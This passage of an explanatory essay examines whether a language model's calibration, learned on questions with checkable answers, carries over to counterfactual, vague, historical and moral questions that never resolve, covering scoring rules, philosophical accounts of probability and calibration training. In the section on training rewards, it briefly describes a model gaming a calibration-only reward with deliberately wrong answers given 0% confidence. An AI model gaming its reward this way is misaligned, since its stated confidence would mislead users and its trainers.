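# Whether calibration learned on resolvable questions transfers to questions that never resolve

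## What do calibration and a never-resolving question mean?

Calibration is how closely a forecaster's stated probabilities match how often the claims given those probabilities are true. If a calibrated forecaster gives each of a thousand claims a 70% probability, about 700 of them are true. Weather forecasters used the idea long before computer scientists did. Researchers now apply it to language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which will give a probability for almost any claim.

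Suppose someone asks a model whether the Danube is longer than the Dnieper, and whether the First World War would have broken out in 1914 if Archduke Franz Ferdinand had survived his visit to Sarajevo. The model answers yes to both, each with a probability of 70%. A tester can check the first answer in an atlas, group it with the model's other 70% answers, and count how many were right. The tester can never check the second answer, because there is no record of 1914 without the assassination.

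The two numbers look alike, and a reader will probably trust them equally. But the usual ways of teaching and testing calibration compare probabilities with known answers, so a model learned when to say 70% from questions like the one about the rivers. Does that learning carry over to the question about Sarajevo? Answering this requires first explaining how to score a probability and what is missing when no answer arrives.

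### Scoring ten forecasts

Calibration belongs to a set of forecasts, never to one. Lane (2025), in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, takes a confidence of 0.7 as an example. If the claim is true, the forecast misses by 0.3; if it is false, by 0.7; no outcome brings the miss to zero. Yet a forecaster who gives 0.7 to ten claims, seven of them true, is perfectly calibrated on those ten. (Ten is very few. Even if each claim really has a 70% chance, independently of the others, exactly seven come true only about 27% of the time, so a serious test needs hundreds of answers.)

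The standard score for probabilities is the Brier score, which comes from a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, complained that existing schemes tempted forecasters to hedge or play the system instead of studying the weather. The modern Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. The best possible score is 0 and the worst is 1. Brier's original version counted "rain" and "no rain" separately, so its scores are twice as high.

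Squaring the gap is what removes the temptation. Say a forecaster believes a claim has probability p but states x. Her expected penalty is

p(1 − x)² + (1 − p)x² = (x − p)² + p(1 − p).

If a forecaster believes an event has probability p and states x, her expected squared penalty is p(1 − p) + (x − p)². Her forecast affects only the second term, which is zero when she states what she believes. If she believes 70%, she expects a penalty of 0.21 for saying so, 0.25 for saying 50%, and 0.30 for claiming certainty. If the penalty were the unsquared gap between forecast and outcome, she would have an incentive to exaggerate, because she would expect 0.42 for saying 70% and only 0.30 for claiming certainty.

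Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a score proper if a forecaster can't expect to do better than by reporting what she believes, and strictly proper if she expects any other report to do worse. The Brier score and the logarithmic score are both strictly proper. The logarithmic score penalises a forecaster by the negative logarithm of the probability she gave to what happened, so the penalty is infinite if she gave it zero. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020) point out in *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* that counting how often forecasts fall on the right side of 50% is proper but not strictly proper, because a true claim earns the same score at 51% as at 99%. Propriety guarantees only that honest reporting gives the best expected score by the forecaster's own beliefs, even if those beliefs are foolish. All of these scores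 require a known outcome, recorded as 1 or 0.

A forecaster judges ten claims, five of which are true. She gives 90% to five claims, and four of these are true. She gives 10% to the other five, and one of these is true. Eight of her forecasts are off by 0.1, for a squared error of 0.01 each, and two are off by 0.9, for a squared error of 0.81 each. The squared errors add up to 1.70, so her Brier score, which is their average, is 0.17.

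Her calibration error is calculated differently. Of the claims she put at 90%, 80% are true, and of those she put at 10%, 20% are true. Each group is off by ten percentage points, so the average gap, weighted by group size, is 0.10. Researchers call this the expected calibration error. A model may produce hundreds of different probabilities, so they first sort its forecasts into bins, usually ten, and compare the average probability in each bin with the share of claims in it that are true.

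Calibration results can depend heavily on the choice of bins. Dimitriadis and colleagues plotted the same rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger, using nine, ten and eleven bins, and got drastically different calibration plots. Binning methods also differ between papers. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) put an equal number of predictions in each bin, while others use bins of equal width. Small differences in calibration error between two papers therefore mean little.

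How forecasts are recorded also matters. The forecaster's average probability is 50% and half of her claims are true, so comparing only those averages would miss her overconfidence. But giving a claim a 10% probability means giving its denial 90%. When her forecasts are recorded as confidence in the answer she favours, they are all 90%, but she is right only 80% of the time, which shows that she is overconfident. Studies of language models mostly record confidence in this way. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested eleven models from 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions and found that confidence in the favoured answer averaged 88%, while only 79% of those answers were correct.

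### Calibrated and useless

The Brier score mixes two virtues, and for most purposes one wants to see them separately. Group the forecasts by stated probability. For each group let w be its share of all the forecasts, f the stated probability and o the share of its claims that are true; let b be the base rate, the share of true claims in the whole set. Then

Brier score = Σ w(f − o)² − Σ w(o − b)² + b(1 − b).

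The term Σ w(f − o)² is the weighted sum of the squared calibration gaps. The sum being subtracted measures discrimination, the ability to give true claims higher probabilities than false ones. It grows as the share of true claims in each group moves further from the base rate. (Meteorologists call it "resolution", which has nothing to do with a question being resolved.) The remaining term, b(1 − b), is the uncertainty in the set of claims. It is largest when half the claims are true, and the forecaster can't affect it. *Calibrated Top-1 Uncertainty estimates for classification by score based models* (2019) gives the decomposition in this form, and *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) proves that every strictly proper score has a corresponding one.

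Here is the split for the ten claims, with two rivals added. One sorts the claims into the same two groups but assigns them 80% and 20%. The other assigns 50% to every claim.

| Forecasts on the same ten claims | Calibration term | Discrimination | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% or 10% | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| 80% or 20% | 0 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| always 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

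The forecaster who always states the base rate is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts don't help anyone decide which claims to believe, and the overconfident forecaster gets a much better Brier score. Similarly, a language model that answers 79% of questions correctly could achieve zero calibration error by assigning 79% confidence to every answer, without distinguishing correct answers from incorrect ones.

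The formula is exact only when forecasts take a few distinct values. If every forecast is different, each group holds one claim, so the discrimination and uncertainty terms cancel and, as Lane notes, the calibration term equals the entire score. Dimitriadis and colleagues avoid this by fitting the best rising curve from stated probabilities to outcomes. They define miscalibration as the amount the forecaster's score would fall if she replaced her stated probabilities with the curve's values. For the ten claims, the curve changes 90% to 80% and 10% to 20%, which again lowers the score by 0.01.

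Some language models can rank hypotheses better than chance and still give them poorly calibrated probabilities. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) gave models experimental results and asked how probable a related biological hypothesis was. Half of the hypotheses in the test set had support. Claude Opus 5 gave a supported hypothesis a higher probability than an unsupported one about 75% of the time, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so about 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Yet neither model's Brier score was significantly better than the 0.25 that comes from answering 50% every time.

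A forecaster also has to know the base rate to state it. In Brier's example, it rained on three of ten occasions. Always saying 30% would have scored 0.21 on the modern scale, but a forecaster would learn only afterwards that 30% was the right figure. If she had used a long-run average of 20%, she would have scored 0.22, only slightly worse. The loss can be much larger. If a forecaster was calibrated when she always said 50%, and she keeps saying it on a set where only a fifth of the claims are true, her calibration error rises from zero to 0.30. On questions that never resolve, nobody can count the true claims, so nobody can tell what the base rate is or whether an old habit still fits it.

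### Why no answer arrives

A question is resolvable when an agreed procedure will answer it, such as looking in an atlas or waiting for an election and reading the official count. Questions can be unresolvable for quite different reasons.

- The answer comes too late. Will the average sea level in 2300 stand more than two metres above its level in 2000? Instruments can settle this, but today's forecasters will be dead.
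- The question concerns a counterfactual, a course of events that did not happen. The Sarajevo question is one.
- The evidence is lost. Did rain fall on the site of Rome on 1 March 500 BC? It did or it didn't, and no record survives.
- The terms are vague. Will remote work be common in 2040? People could agree on every employment figure for 2040 and still disagree about "common".
- The dispute is about values. Is it wrong to kill an animal painlessly for food? Agreement about everything the animal feels would not end the argument.

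Of these, only the sea-level question has lateness as its sole problem. It will have an ordinary answer, but too late to give feedback to anyone now alive. Forecasters can at least practise on ten-year forecasts of sea level. Lost evidence occasionally turns up, but no one can plan a test around that. The vague question becomes resolvable if its author rewrites it, for instance as "Will more than a quarter of employees work from home at least three days a week?" But that is a different question, and a good probability for it helps with the original only as far as the threshold captures what people meant by "common".

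Waiting does not help resolve the counterfactual or the dispute over values. In the Roman weather example, it either rained or it didn't, so a set of probabilities for a thousand such days would be well or badly calibrated even though nobody could find out which. But philosophers disagree about whether moral claims are true or false in that way, and some have the same worry about counterfactuals. There are rival accounts of what calibration could mean for such claims.

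A forecast can sometimes be scored even when the question has no individual outcome. In one test, Michael and colleagues gave models the sex and current age of a hypothetical person and asked them to guess the person's age at death, along with the probability that the guess was within a given number of years of the truth. The researchers calculated the correct probability from US life tables. On the hardest version, where the guess had to be within a year, the models averaged 34.2% confidence when the true chance was 9.6%. This scoring is possible because millions of recorded deaths supply the frequency. No comparable records exist for what would have happened in Europe if the Archduke had lived.

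A question can be contested whether or not it ever resolves. A contested question is one on which informed people disagree, either about the answer or about what would settle it. Some contested questions do resolve. Geologists argued for decades over whether continents move, until evidence from the sea floor ended the dispute in the 1960s. The question about Roman rain will never resolve, yet nobody argues about it. While a dispute lasts, there is no answer key that both sides accept, and tests of language models depend on such a key more than is obvious. Kadavath and colleagues say they judge whether an answer is correct "according to accepted truth in the wider world", meaning according to humans.

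### Where a model's 70% comes from

A human forecaster states their confidence as a number. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) sorts the ways of getting such a number from a language model into three families: token probabilities, stated confidence, and agreement among repeated answers.

A language model writes by assigning a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and those probabilities can serve as a measure of confidence. This is simplest for multiple-choice questions, where the probability of the letter B is the model's probability for option B. Confidence is harder to measure for free-form answers, because "Washington" and "George Washington" split the probability even though they mean the same thing. Kadavath and colleagues therefore also had models propose an answer, asked them whether it was true or false, and used the probability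 of "True" as the measure of confidence.

The model can also state its confidence in its answer by writing a number such as "70%". *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) cites earlier studies showing that, in models tuned on human ratings, these stated numbers can be better calibrated than raw token probabilities, though they still shift with the wording of the prompt.

Token probabilities also shift a lot with the prompt. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) held each answer fixed and changed only the text before it, using five open models and four sets of questions. The average token score was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after a prompt that asked for a best guess and its probability. In 8 of the 20 pairings of model and question set, this change reversed whether the token score or the stated probability was better calibrated. Changing the formula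 for calibration error affected the comparison far less. A claim that a model is calibrated is therefore incomplete unless it specifies how confidence was measured and after what prompt.

Agreement between a model's answers can be measured without access to its internals. *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025) gives an example in which the model is asked the same question ten times, with some randomness in the sampling, and the most common answer appears six times, so the confidence is 0.6. This figure runs slightly high because the most common answer in a small sample often comes out ahead partly by luck. In *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering*, Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) correct for this by choosing the answer on one batch of samples and measuring its frequency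 on another. They also warn that a model can give the same wrong answer every time. On the rivers, the atlas would reveal this error. On Sarajevo, seven "yes" answers in ten runs would also give 70%, but that figure measures how the model's answers vary from run to run, and there is no outcome to compare it with.

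## What would it be to be calibrated about a question with no recorded answer?

Suppose a forecaster gives each of these claims a probability of 70%:

- More than 800,000 people were living in the city of Rome on the day Augustus died in AD 14.
- The First World War would have broken out in 1914 even if Franz Ferdinand had survived his visit to Sarajevo.
- A person of 38 is middle-aged.
- It is wrong to kill an animal painlessly for food.

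Nobody will ever score these forecasts, but her 70% might still be right in some sense, and it could be right in one sense and badly wrong in another. It might be that 70% of claims like this are true, although no one can count them, or that some specified procedure would have answered "yes" 70% of the time. The number might match what informed people think, or what ideal judges would conclude. Or there may be nothing for it to match, and one can ask only that it cohere with her other probabilities and fit her evidence.

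### True answers that nobody can count

The Roman claim is the easiest. Quibbles about who counted as a resident aside, the city either had more than 800,000 people or it didn't. As with the rain on the site of Rome, a historian's probabilities for many such claims would be well or badly calibrated even if no ancient records survived.

Van Fraassen's *Calibration* (1983) defends calibration as a standard for belief. He distinguishes whether an opinion is reasonable, which people should be able to judge when someone forms it, from whether events vindicate it. A single day can't vindicate a forecast of rain, but a year of weather can vindicate a year of forecasts if they are calibrated. For van Fraassen, calibration vindicates probability judgments as truth vindicates plain assertions.

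He imagines a forecaster who sorts each day into a class of similar days, estimates how often it rains in that class, and gives the estimate as her forecast. If the classes don't overlap and her estimates are correct for the days she faces, she will be perfectly calibrated. This is because the days she gave a 60% chance of rain all come from classes in which it rained 60% of the time, so it rained on 60% of them.

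This argument assumes that every claim is either true or false, and the Sarajevo claim may be neither in the ordinary way. Lewis (1973), in *Counterfactuals*, held roughly that "war would have broken out" is true only if war breaks out in all the possible worlds most like ours in which the Archduke lives. If it breaks out in only some of them, then that claim and "war would not have broken out" are both false. Of a thousand such claims forecast at 70%, almost none could then be true, even if war breaks out in 70% of the relevant worlds each time. Stalnaker (1981), in *A Defense of Conditional Excluded Middle*, held that one or the other must be true, even where nothing settles which. So the calibrated number depends partly on what "would" means, which more knowledge of 1914 won't settle.

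Vague words raise a similar problem. Williamson (1994), in *Vagueness*, argued that middle age has a sharp boundary and that we can't know where it is. On that view, the claim about the 38-year-old is true or false, like the one about Rome. Many philosophers find this hard to believe and say that borderline claims are neither true nor false, which leaves no right answer to count when measuring calibration.

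### Which claims belong together?

Even for Rome, "70% of claims like this" is incomplete until someone says which claims count as alike. In an example from van Fraassen, a forecaster gives a probability of one in six to rain, and the same probability to an ace on each of a thousand throws of a fair die. She will probably be well calibrated on the 1,001 forecasts taken together, whether or not she can judge the weather.

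A model can look calibrated overall while being badly calibrated on questions that never resolve. Say it gives 70% to 1,000 checkable claims, of which 700 are true, and also to 50 claims about lost history, all of which are false. Its hit rate on the whole collection is still 67%. Being calibrated about lost history therefore has to mean being calibrated on those 50 claims alone.

But the claims could be grouped in many ways, and each grouping could give a different frequency. The Sarajevo claim belongs with the great-power crises over Morocco, Bosnia and the Balkans in the preceding decade, which ended without a general war. It also belongs with arms races between rival alliances, and with claims about 1914 that historians find plausible. Philosophers usually treat this reference-class problem as a difficulty for people who define probability as frequency. Hájek (2007), in *The reference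 class problem is your problem too*, argued that versions of the other main interpretations face it as well, including the one on which probabilities are personal degrees of belief. He proposed treating conditional probability as basic, so that there is a probability of war given a great-power crisis and another given an arms race, and neither is *the* probability of war. That removes one puzzle, but Hájek concedes that someone who has to act must still decide which probability to use.

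Medicine has a version of the same dispute. Devanesan (2023), in *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case*, responds to a proposal that doctors treat a patient's probability as a degree of belief about that one patient. A doctor who does so still has to decide which facts about the patient should count. Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, are more hopeful about large sets of predictions. They argue that statistical tools can reduce the problem across a whole set, though they can't solve it for an individual. Those tools need data, and we have none on what would have happened if the Archduke had lived.

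Van Fraassen doesn't think a forecaster needs a rule for choosing classes. He thinks reason sets limits and leaves room for choice within them: "Rationality is only bridled irrationality." That may be true of a weather forecaster, who can eventually test those choices against a year of weather, but it is less reassuring for someone whose questions never resolve.

### Naming a procedure

When a question has no recorded answer, a forecaster can choose a procedure and predict what it would return. In the test where models guessed a hypothetical person's age at death, that procedure was to consult life tables. Dixon (2026), in *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities*, takes a more general approach, starting with a probability model that links a hidden state, such as a patient's need for urgent care, to the evidence. The target is the probability of each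 state given that evidence, as determined by the model.

In his running example, a language model puts 45% on the phrase "urgent review" and 15% on "immediate escalation". The two phrases mean the same thing, so their probabilities add up to 60% for urgency. A correction fitted on other cases might then lower this to 51%. In experiments with two language models, probabilities obtained this way did better than the percentages the models printed. The target is itself a probability, so no single case needs a recorded outcome. But someone has to specify the probability model, and a forecaster who matches it is only as accurate as that model.

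For Rome, the procedure might be a census by Augustus's officials on the day he died. If they left out slaves, the census might have given "no" when the true answer was "yes", and a forecaster calibrated to the census would be wrong about the city. For Sarajevo, the procedure might be a computer simulation of European politics, run a thousand times from June 1914 with the Archduke alive. If war breaks out in 700 runs, 70% is the correct forecast for the simulation. Another team might model the Kaiser's behavior differently and get war in only 300, and no archive would show which team was right.

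Asking a randomly chosen English speaker is a sensible procedure for deciding whether a 38-year-old is middle-aged, and repeating it gives a real frequency of "yes" answers. Checking whether the person is over 40 is also a procedure, but for a 38-year-old it always gives "no". Juries of citizens drawn by lot could give verdicts on whether killing animals is permissible. But a vegetarian who expects most juries to permit it can still think it wrong without being mistaken about juries, because she is judging whether the killing is wrong rather than predicting their verdicts.

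The procedure therefore works best where it is already part of what people mean, as it arguably is for middle age. In other cases, it gives an exact answer to a different question from the one asked.

### Matching the judges

Researchers who build language models often have several people label the same example. The labels often disagree, and the researchers usually treat the majority's answer as correct. Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022), in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*, argued that measuring calibration against that answer makes no sense.

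ChaosNLI is a collection of sentence pairs. For each pair, 100 people judged whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. The pairs were chosen because they had split an earlier panel of five. An oracle that knew exactly how the votes fell would give "follows" 60% if 60 people chose it. The standard test counts the majority's answer as correct, so the oracle would always be right, and with only 60% confidence it would look underconfident by 40 points. On the part of the data tested, the oracle had an expected calibration error of 0.25. RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, scored better, at 0.14, although it represented the votes much less faithfully.

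Baan and colleagues propose comparing a model's probabilities with people's votes on each item. Their strictest measure is half the sum of the absolute differences. If people split 60%, 30% and 10% while the model says 80%, 15% and 5%, the model is off by 0.20. Temperature scaling, a standard correction, uses one setting to make all of a model's probabilities more or less extreme. It cut RoBERTa's calibration error against the majority vote from 0.14 to 0.03, but the model's average distance from the votes fell only from 0.26 to 0.22.

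In *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026) compute the usual calibration error, but for each item they treat one randomly drawn person's label as correct. The oracle passes this test, because a random person agrees with its 60% answer 60% of the time. They also constructed an example in which people split 70 to 30 on one group of items. Temperature scaling fitted to majority labels made the model confident where people were divided. It lowered the error against majority labels from 3.25% to 1.11%, but raised the error against randomly drawn labels from 6.26% to 9.64%.

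A model can learn the spread of opinion with a small correction. *Calibrate, Don't Retrain* (2026) studies how severe people judge cyberbullying to be. A correction with twelve parameters brought a model to within 0.144 of the annotators' labels on one measure of distance. Training the model on the spread as well reduced the distance only to 0.137.

*Express Your Doubts* (2025) objects that Baan and colleagues simply define this as calibration, although the share of people who give an answer can differ from the probability that the answer is correct. Suppose 101 judges each have an independent 60% chance of being right. About 60% of them will give the right answer, but the majority will be right about 98% of the time. A forecaster deciding whether to believe the majority needs the 98% figure. If the judges share a source of error, though, adding more of them may not make the majority any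 more accurate.

*Interpreting Predictive Probabilities* (Baan et al., 2024) draws a similar distinction. A probability can express how likely the model is to be wrong, or how a population divides over the answer. When a model spreads its probability evenly over the options, a user can't tell from the numbers alone whether the prediction is untrustworthy or all the options are plausible.

The vote among competent speakers is a reasonable target for forecasts about whether someone is middle-aged. If 70% of them call a 38-year-old middle-aged, there may be nothing further to know (unless Williamson is right). Historians' votes are less useful for questions about Rome, because historians work from the same few sources and may all be wrong together. Most geologists in 1940 rejected the idea that continents move, so a forecaster who matched them would have given a low probability to something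 true. Historians' opinions about Sarajevo have the same weakness, and polls about animals record only what people currently accept.

One way to avoid this problem may be to define calibration by the verdicts of idealised judges, who have all the evidence and unlimited time and make no errors of reasoning. If these judges would all agree, a forecaster's 70% is calibrated when they would say "yes" to 70% of the claims given that probability. But for the question about Rome, the evidence may be too thin for even perfect reasoners to agree. For the moral question, someone has to decide what makes a judge ideal, and requiring equal sympathy for every creature that can feel would already settle much of the argument about animals.

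### When only coherence is left

If nothing outside the forecaster can settle whether 70% is right, perhaps we should look only at how her opinions fit together. Van Fraassen's main result connects this idea to calibration. He holds that an opinion is unreasonable if nothing that could happen would vindicate it. A set of probabilities passes his test if we can add further cases, each with the same probabilities as the original, so that the frequencies in some possible world come as close as we like to the stated numbers. He proved that this can be done exactly when the probabilities obey the ordinary axioms of probability.

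One half of the proof assigns the imagined cases to the possibilities in the stated proportions. The other half relies on the fact that frequencies obey the axioms of probability. Suppose someone gives 70% to Rome having more than 800,000 people and 70% to its having 800,000 or fewer. The true frequencies must add up to 100%, so we know without a census that her two errors total at least 40 points.

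This standard is easy to meet. A forecaster who gives an event and its negation probabilities of 70% and 30% meets it, and so does one who gives them 5% and 95%. Lad (1984) goes further in *The calibration question*, arguing that long-run frequencies have no bearing on the probability of any particular event. He defines calibration as a property of a person's whole body of opinion. On his definition every coherent body of opinion is well calibrated, so calibration no longer distinguishes a good forecaster from a bad one whose opinions are coherent.

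Dawid (1982), in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, defines calibration without requiring repeated trials under constant conditions, so it can apply to a series of very different questions. He proved that a coherent forecaster who learns each outcome as she goes must be certain that she will be calibrated in the long run. Seidenfeld (1985), in *Calibration, Coherence, and Scoring Rules*, thought this made long-run calibration useless as a standard, because if every coherent forecaster is certain of it, expecting to be calibrated gives no reason to prefer one of them to another.

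Dawid's theorem depends on the forecaster learning the outcomes. Suppose a trick coin is equally likely to have two heads or two tails, and a forecaster must predict a thousand tosses without seeing any of them. She says 50% each time. Her forecasts are coherent, but she knows they will not match the share of heads, which will be either 0% or 100%. With feedback, she would have changed her forecast after one toss. Questions that never resolve give no feedback, so the theorem doesn't apply to them. A thousand claims about Roman towns that all depend on one guess about household size could likewise be nearly all true or nearly all false. Seidenfeld also warned that surveys of calibration are useless unless one considers how the questions depend on each other.

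He also objects that rewarding calibration in the short run tempts people to hedge. Suppose a forecaster thinks five independent claims are 90% likely and five others 10% likely. If she says so, chance variation in such small groups gives her an expected calibration error of about 0.12. If she says 50% for all ten, that error falls to about 0.07, but her expected Brier score worsens from 0.09 to 0.25. She improves her calibration by ignoring what she knows and treating all ten claims as one class, whose frequency is more predictable.

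These probabilities therefore have to be judged mainly by how well they fit the evidence. A historian estimating Rome's population should weigh the built-up area, the grain supply and plausible densities, and would be open to criticism for ignoring them even if the numbers were coherent. The documents from 1914 constrain the Sarajevo forecast in the same way, though less tightly. There is less evidence to weigh on whether a 38-year-old is middle-aged, because the forecaster already knows the person's age. In the moral case, people disagree about whether a strong intuition counts as evidence. None of the four cases has an agreed way to measure how far 70% is from the probability the evidence supports.

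### If moral claims are neither true nor false

Ayer (1936), in *Language, Truth and Logic*, held that a sentence such as "killing animals for food is wrong" expresses a feeling and states nothing that could be true or false. If he was right, there is no proportion of true moral judgements to compare with a forecaster's 70% confidence in them, and no outcome from which to calculate a Brier score.

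The 70% would have to mean something else, such as how strongly she disapproves. But Smith (2002), in *Evaluation, Uncertainty and Motivation*, pointed out that people can be nearly certain that a trivial wrong is wrong, and quite unsure whether something else is wrong even though it would be terrible if it were. Certainty and importance vary separately, so the strength of one feeling can't represent both.

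Some of Ayer's successors do allow people to call moral claims true, in a thin sense in which "it is true that killing is wrong" adds nothing to "killing is wrong". A scorer can then count the true claims, but only by making the moral judgements personally, so a vegetarian and a butcher would give different scores to the same forecasts about whether eating meat is wrong.

Mackie (1977), in *Ethics: Inventing Right and Wrong*, thought that moral claims are meant to state facts, but that there are no moral facts. On his view, questions about whether something is wrong do have correct answers. Every claim that something is wrong is false, so the calibrated probability for each is zero.

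Moral realists, who hold that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks, can give the same account of calibration for moral claims about animals that the historian gives for claims about Rome. Moral truths don't vary from day to day as the weather does, but they don't need to, because the frequency is taken over claims. In the same way, a person can be calibrated about which numbers in a long list are prime, even though whether 7,919 is prime never changes. A historian can test herself on towns with surviving census records, but realists lack comparable practice material. Nearly everyone accepts some moral claims, such as that torturing people for fun is wrong, but a sensible forecaster gives those almost 100%, so they can't show whether she is calibrated when she says 70%.

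Someone undecided between these views can still use the number, as long as she says what it is conditional on. For example, she might think there is a 50% chance that moral claims can be true or false, and a 70% chance that the claim about animals is true if they can. She would then give the claim a 35% chance of being true, a 15% chance of being false and a 50% chance of being neither.

### What transfer would assert

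Suppose a model has become well calibrated on questions about rivers and elections, and now gives 70% to many claims that nobody can check. If those claims have hidden truth values, then to say that its calibration transfers is to predict that about 70% of them are true. That prediction may be false without anyone ever finding out, but only on this reading does 70% mean the same thing for these claims as it does for questions that resolve.

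If a named procedure sets the standard, transfer means that the procedure would return "yes" about 70% of the time on questions given a 70% probability. Researchers can check this wherever they can run the procedure, as with a simulation or a jury. The result applies to the original question only if they have a separate argument that the procedure answers it.

If human judgement is the standard, a model's 70% has to mean different things on the two kinds of question. Informed people can look up which river is longer and agree, so 70% there reflects the model's own ignorance. On the moral question, it would have to reflect disagreement among people. Training on rivers gives no practice at estimating that disagreement, so a model that matched opinion about animals would have learned to do so from something else, such as the arguments about animals in the text it was trained on.

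If we can only ask a model to weigh evidence carefully and keep its probabilities consistent, the claim that calibration transfers is much weaker. It means only that the model keeps doing both on questions with no recorded answer. Two models could do this and still disagree about the Sarajevo claim, with one putting it at 40% and the other at 90%.

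## What does a model learn from calibration training?

A model that is well calibrated on questions about rivers and elections must still give a probability when asked an unresolvable question about Sarajevo. How reliable that probability is depends on what training changed. The model might have become better at judging evidence, or it might only have become less confident in all its answers.

Developers have two main ways to improve a model's calibration. They can correct its scores without changing the model, or they can train the model with a reward for good probabilities.

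### Correcting the scores afterwards

A model's raw score for a yes/no claim is usually a logit, the natural logarithm of the odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). A probability of 50% has a logit of 0, 90% has a logit of about 2.2, and 10% has one of about −2.2. Platt scaling, a method from 1999, turns a logit z into a new probability

p = σ(az + b),

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) converts a logit back into a probability. The developer takes a set of claims with known answers and finds the a and b that give the best logarithmic score on them. Changing a stretches or squeezes all the logits, while changing b moves every claim towards "true" or towards "false".

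Temperature scaling has a single setting, T:

p = σ(z/T).

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) points out that, for yes/no claims, temperature scaling is Platt scaling with b fixed at zero. With several options, one divides each option's logit by the temperature T, then converts the results into probabilities that add up to 1. A temperature above 1 makes forecasts less extreme. At T = 2.5, 99% becomes 86%, 90% becomes 71%, and 50% doesn't change. The favoured answer never changes, so the model is right as often as before. The ranking of yes/no claims by probability doesn't change either, so the model gets no better at telling true claims from false ones.

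Temperature scaling can greatly improve a model's calibration by adjusting a single number. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) applied it to a network that sorted pictures into a hundred categories, and it cut the expected calibration error from 16.5% to 1.3%. A correction with thousands of settings raised the error to 25.5%, because it fitted chance patterns in the small set used for tuning. Kadavath and colleagues tried temperature scaling on a language model that had become badly overconfident after training on human ratings. A temperature of 2.5 largely repaired its calibration on three sets of questions.

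A model's confidence can seem to reflect the limits of its knowledge when someone has only divided all its logits by 2.5. Guo and colleagues assume that the tuning questions and the later questions come from the same distribution. A temperature fitted on questions about rivers reflects how overconfident the model is about rivers. If that temperature is 2.5, it will lower 90% confidence on a question about Sarajevo in 1914 to 71%, regardless of the evidence.

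### Rewarding good probabilities

The other approach changes the model. Suppose the model assigns probability p to a claim and receives a reward of 1 − (p − y)², where y is 1 if the claim turns out to be true and 0 if it turns out to be false. The term (p − y)² is the Brier penalty.

Suppose the training set includes many claims that the model can't tell apart, so it has to give them all the same p. Each true claim pushes p upwards with a strength of 2(1 − p), the rate at which the reward rises as p rises. Each false claim pushes p downwards with a strength of 2p. If a share f of the claims is true, the pushes balance when

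f(1 − p) = (1 − f)p,

which gives p = f. If 620 of 1,000 such claims are true, the best the model can do is to say 62%. *ConfTuner* (2025), which uses a version of the Brier score to train models to state their confidence, calls the target the conditional correctness probability: the chance that the answer is correct given the input.

A single outcome can push a good forecast the wrong way. *We should be scaling RL on forecasting*, a forum post, compares this to learning to predict the next word when that word is a typo, and argues that averaging over many updates solves the problem. When a model gives claims a 90% chance of being true, one false claim pushes the forecast down nine times as hard as one true claim pushes it up, so nine true claims and one false one leave it unchanged.

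To get the average reward over the whole training set, add up the kinds of claim the model can distinguish, writing w for the share of training questions of each kind:

Σ w[1 − f(1 − f) − (p − f)²].

A kind of claim that never appears in training has w = 0, so the probability the model gives it drops out of the sum. The reward is the same whether the model gives Sarajevo 40% or 95%. The proof that this reward favours calibration therefore applies only to the training questions and doesn't show what the model will do with other kinds.

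If a model chooses its own answers and is rewarded only for calibration, it can get a perfect score by giving a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, avoid this by giving one point for a correct answer and subtracting the Brier penalty. If an answer has a chance p of being right and the model reports that chance as its confidence, the expected reward is p − p(1 − p) = p², which is always higher for an answer more likely to be right. A logarithmic penalty wouldn't work here, because an answer with a 50% chance of being right would have an expected reward of 0.50 − 0.69 = −0.19, while a deliberately wrong answer could get 0. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) reports cases in practical datasets where training raised the reward by exploiting the confidence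 score.

In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) imagine users who differ in how sure the model must be before they want an answer. For a user with threshold t, a right answer earns 1, a wrong answer earns −1, and "I don't know" earns 2t − 1, so answering has the higher expected reward exactly when the chance of being right exceeds t. Averaging over all thresholds from 0 to 1 gives the same reward that Damani and colleagues use.

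They also put the threshold in the prompt and rewarded the model according to it. An ideal reasoner would have answered only when its chance of being right exceeded the threshold. The trained model's refusals hardly depended on the threshold, even in mathematics, the subject it was trained on. So a model can fail to learn the best strategy for its reward even within its training subject.

### Four things the model might have learned

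Suppose a model gave 90% probability, before calibration training, to the claim that war would have broken out in 1914 anyway. Training on other questions could change this figure in quite different ways.

The model may have learned to be less confident about everything. It would then lower a probability of 90% to perhaps 71%, as a temperature of 2.5 would. This improves its calibration on counterfactuals if it was as overconfident about them as about the training topics, and worsens it if it was already too cautious about them.

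The model may instead have learned base rates. If 62% of its "yes" answers to history questions in training were right, it could assign 62% to its "yes" answer about Sarajevo without using any information about 1914.

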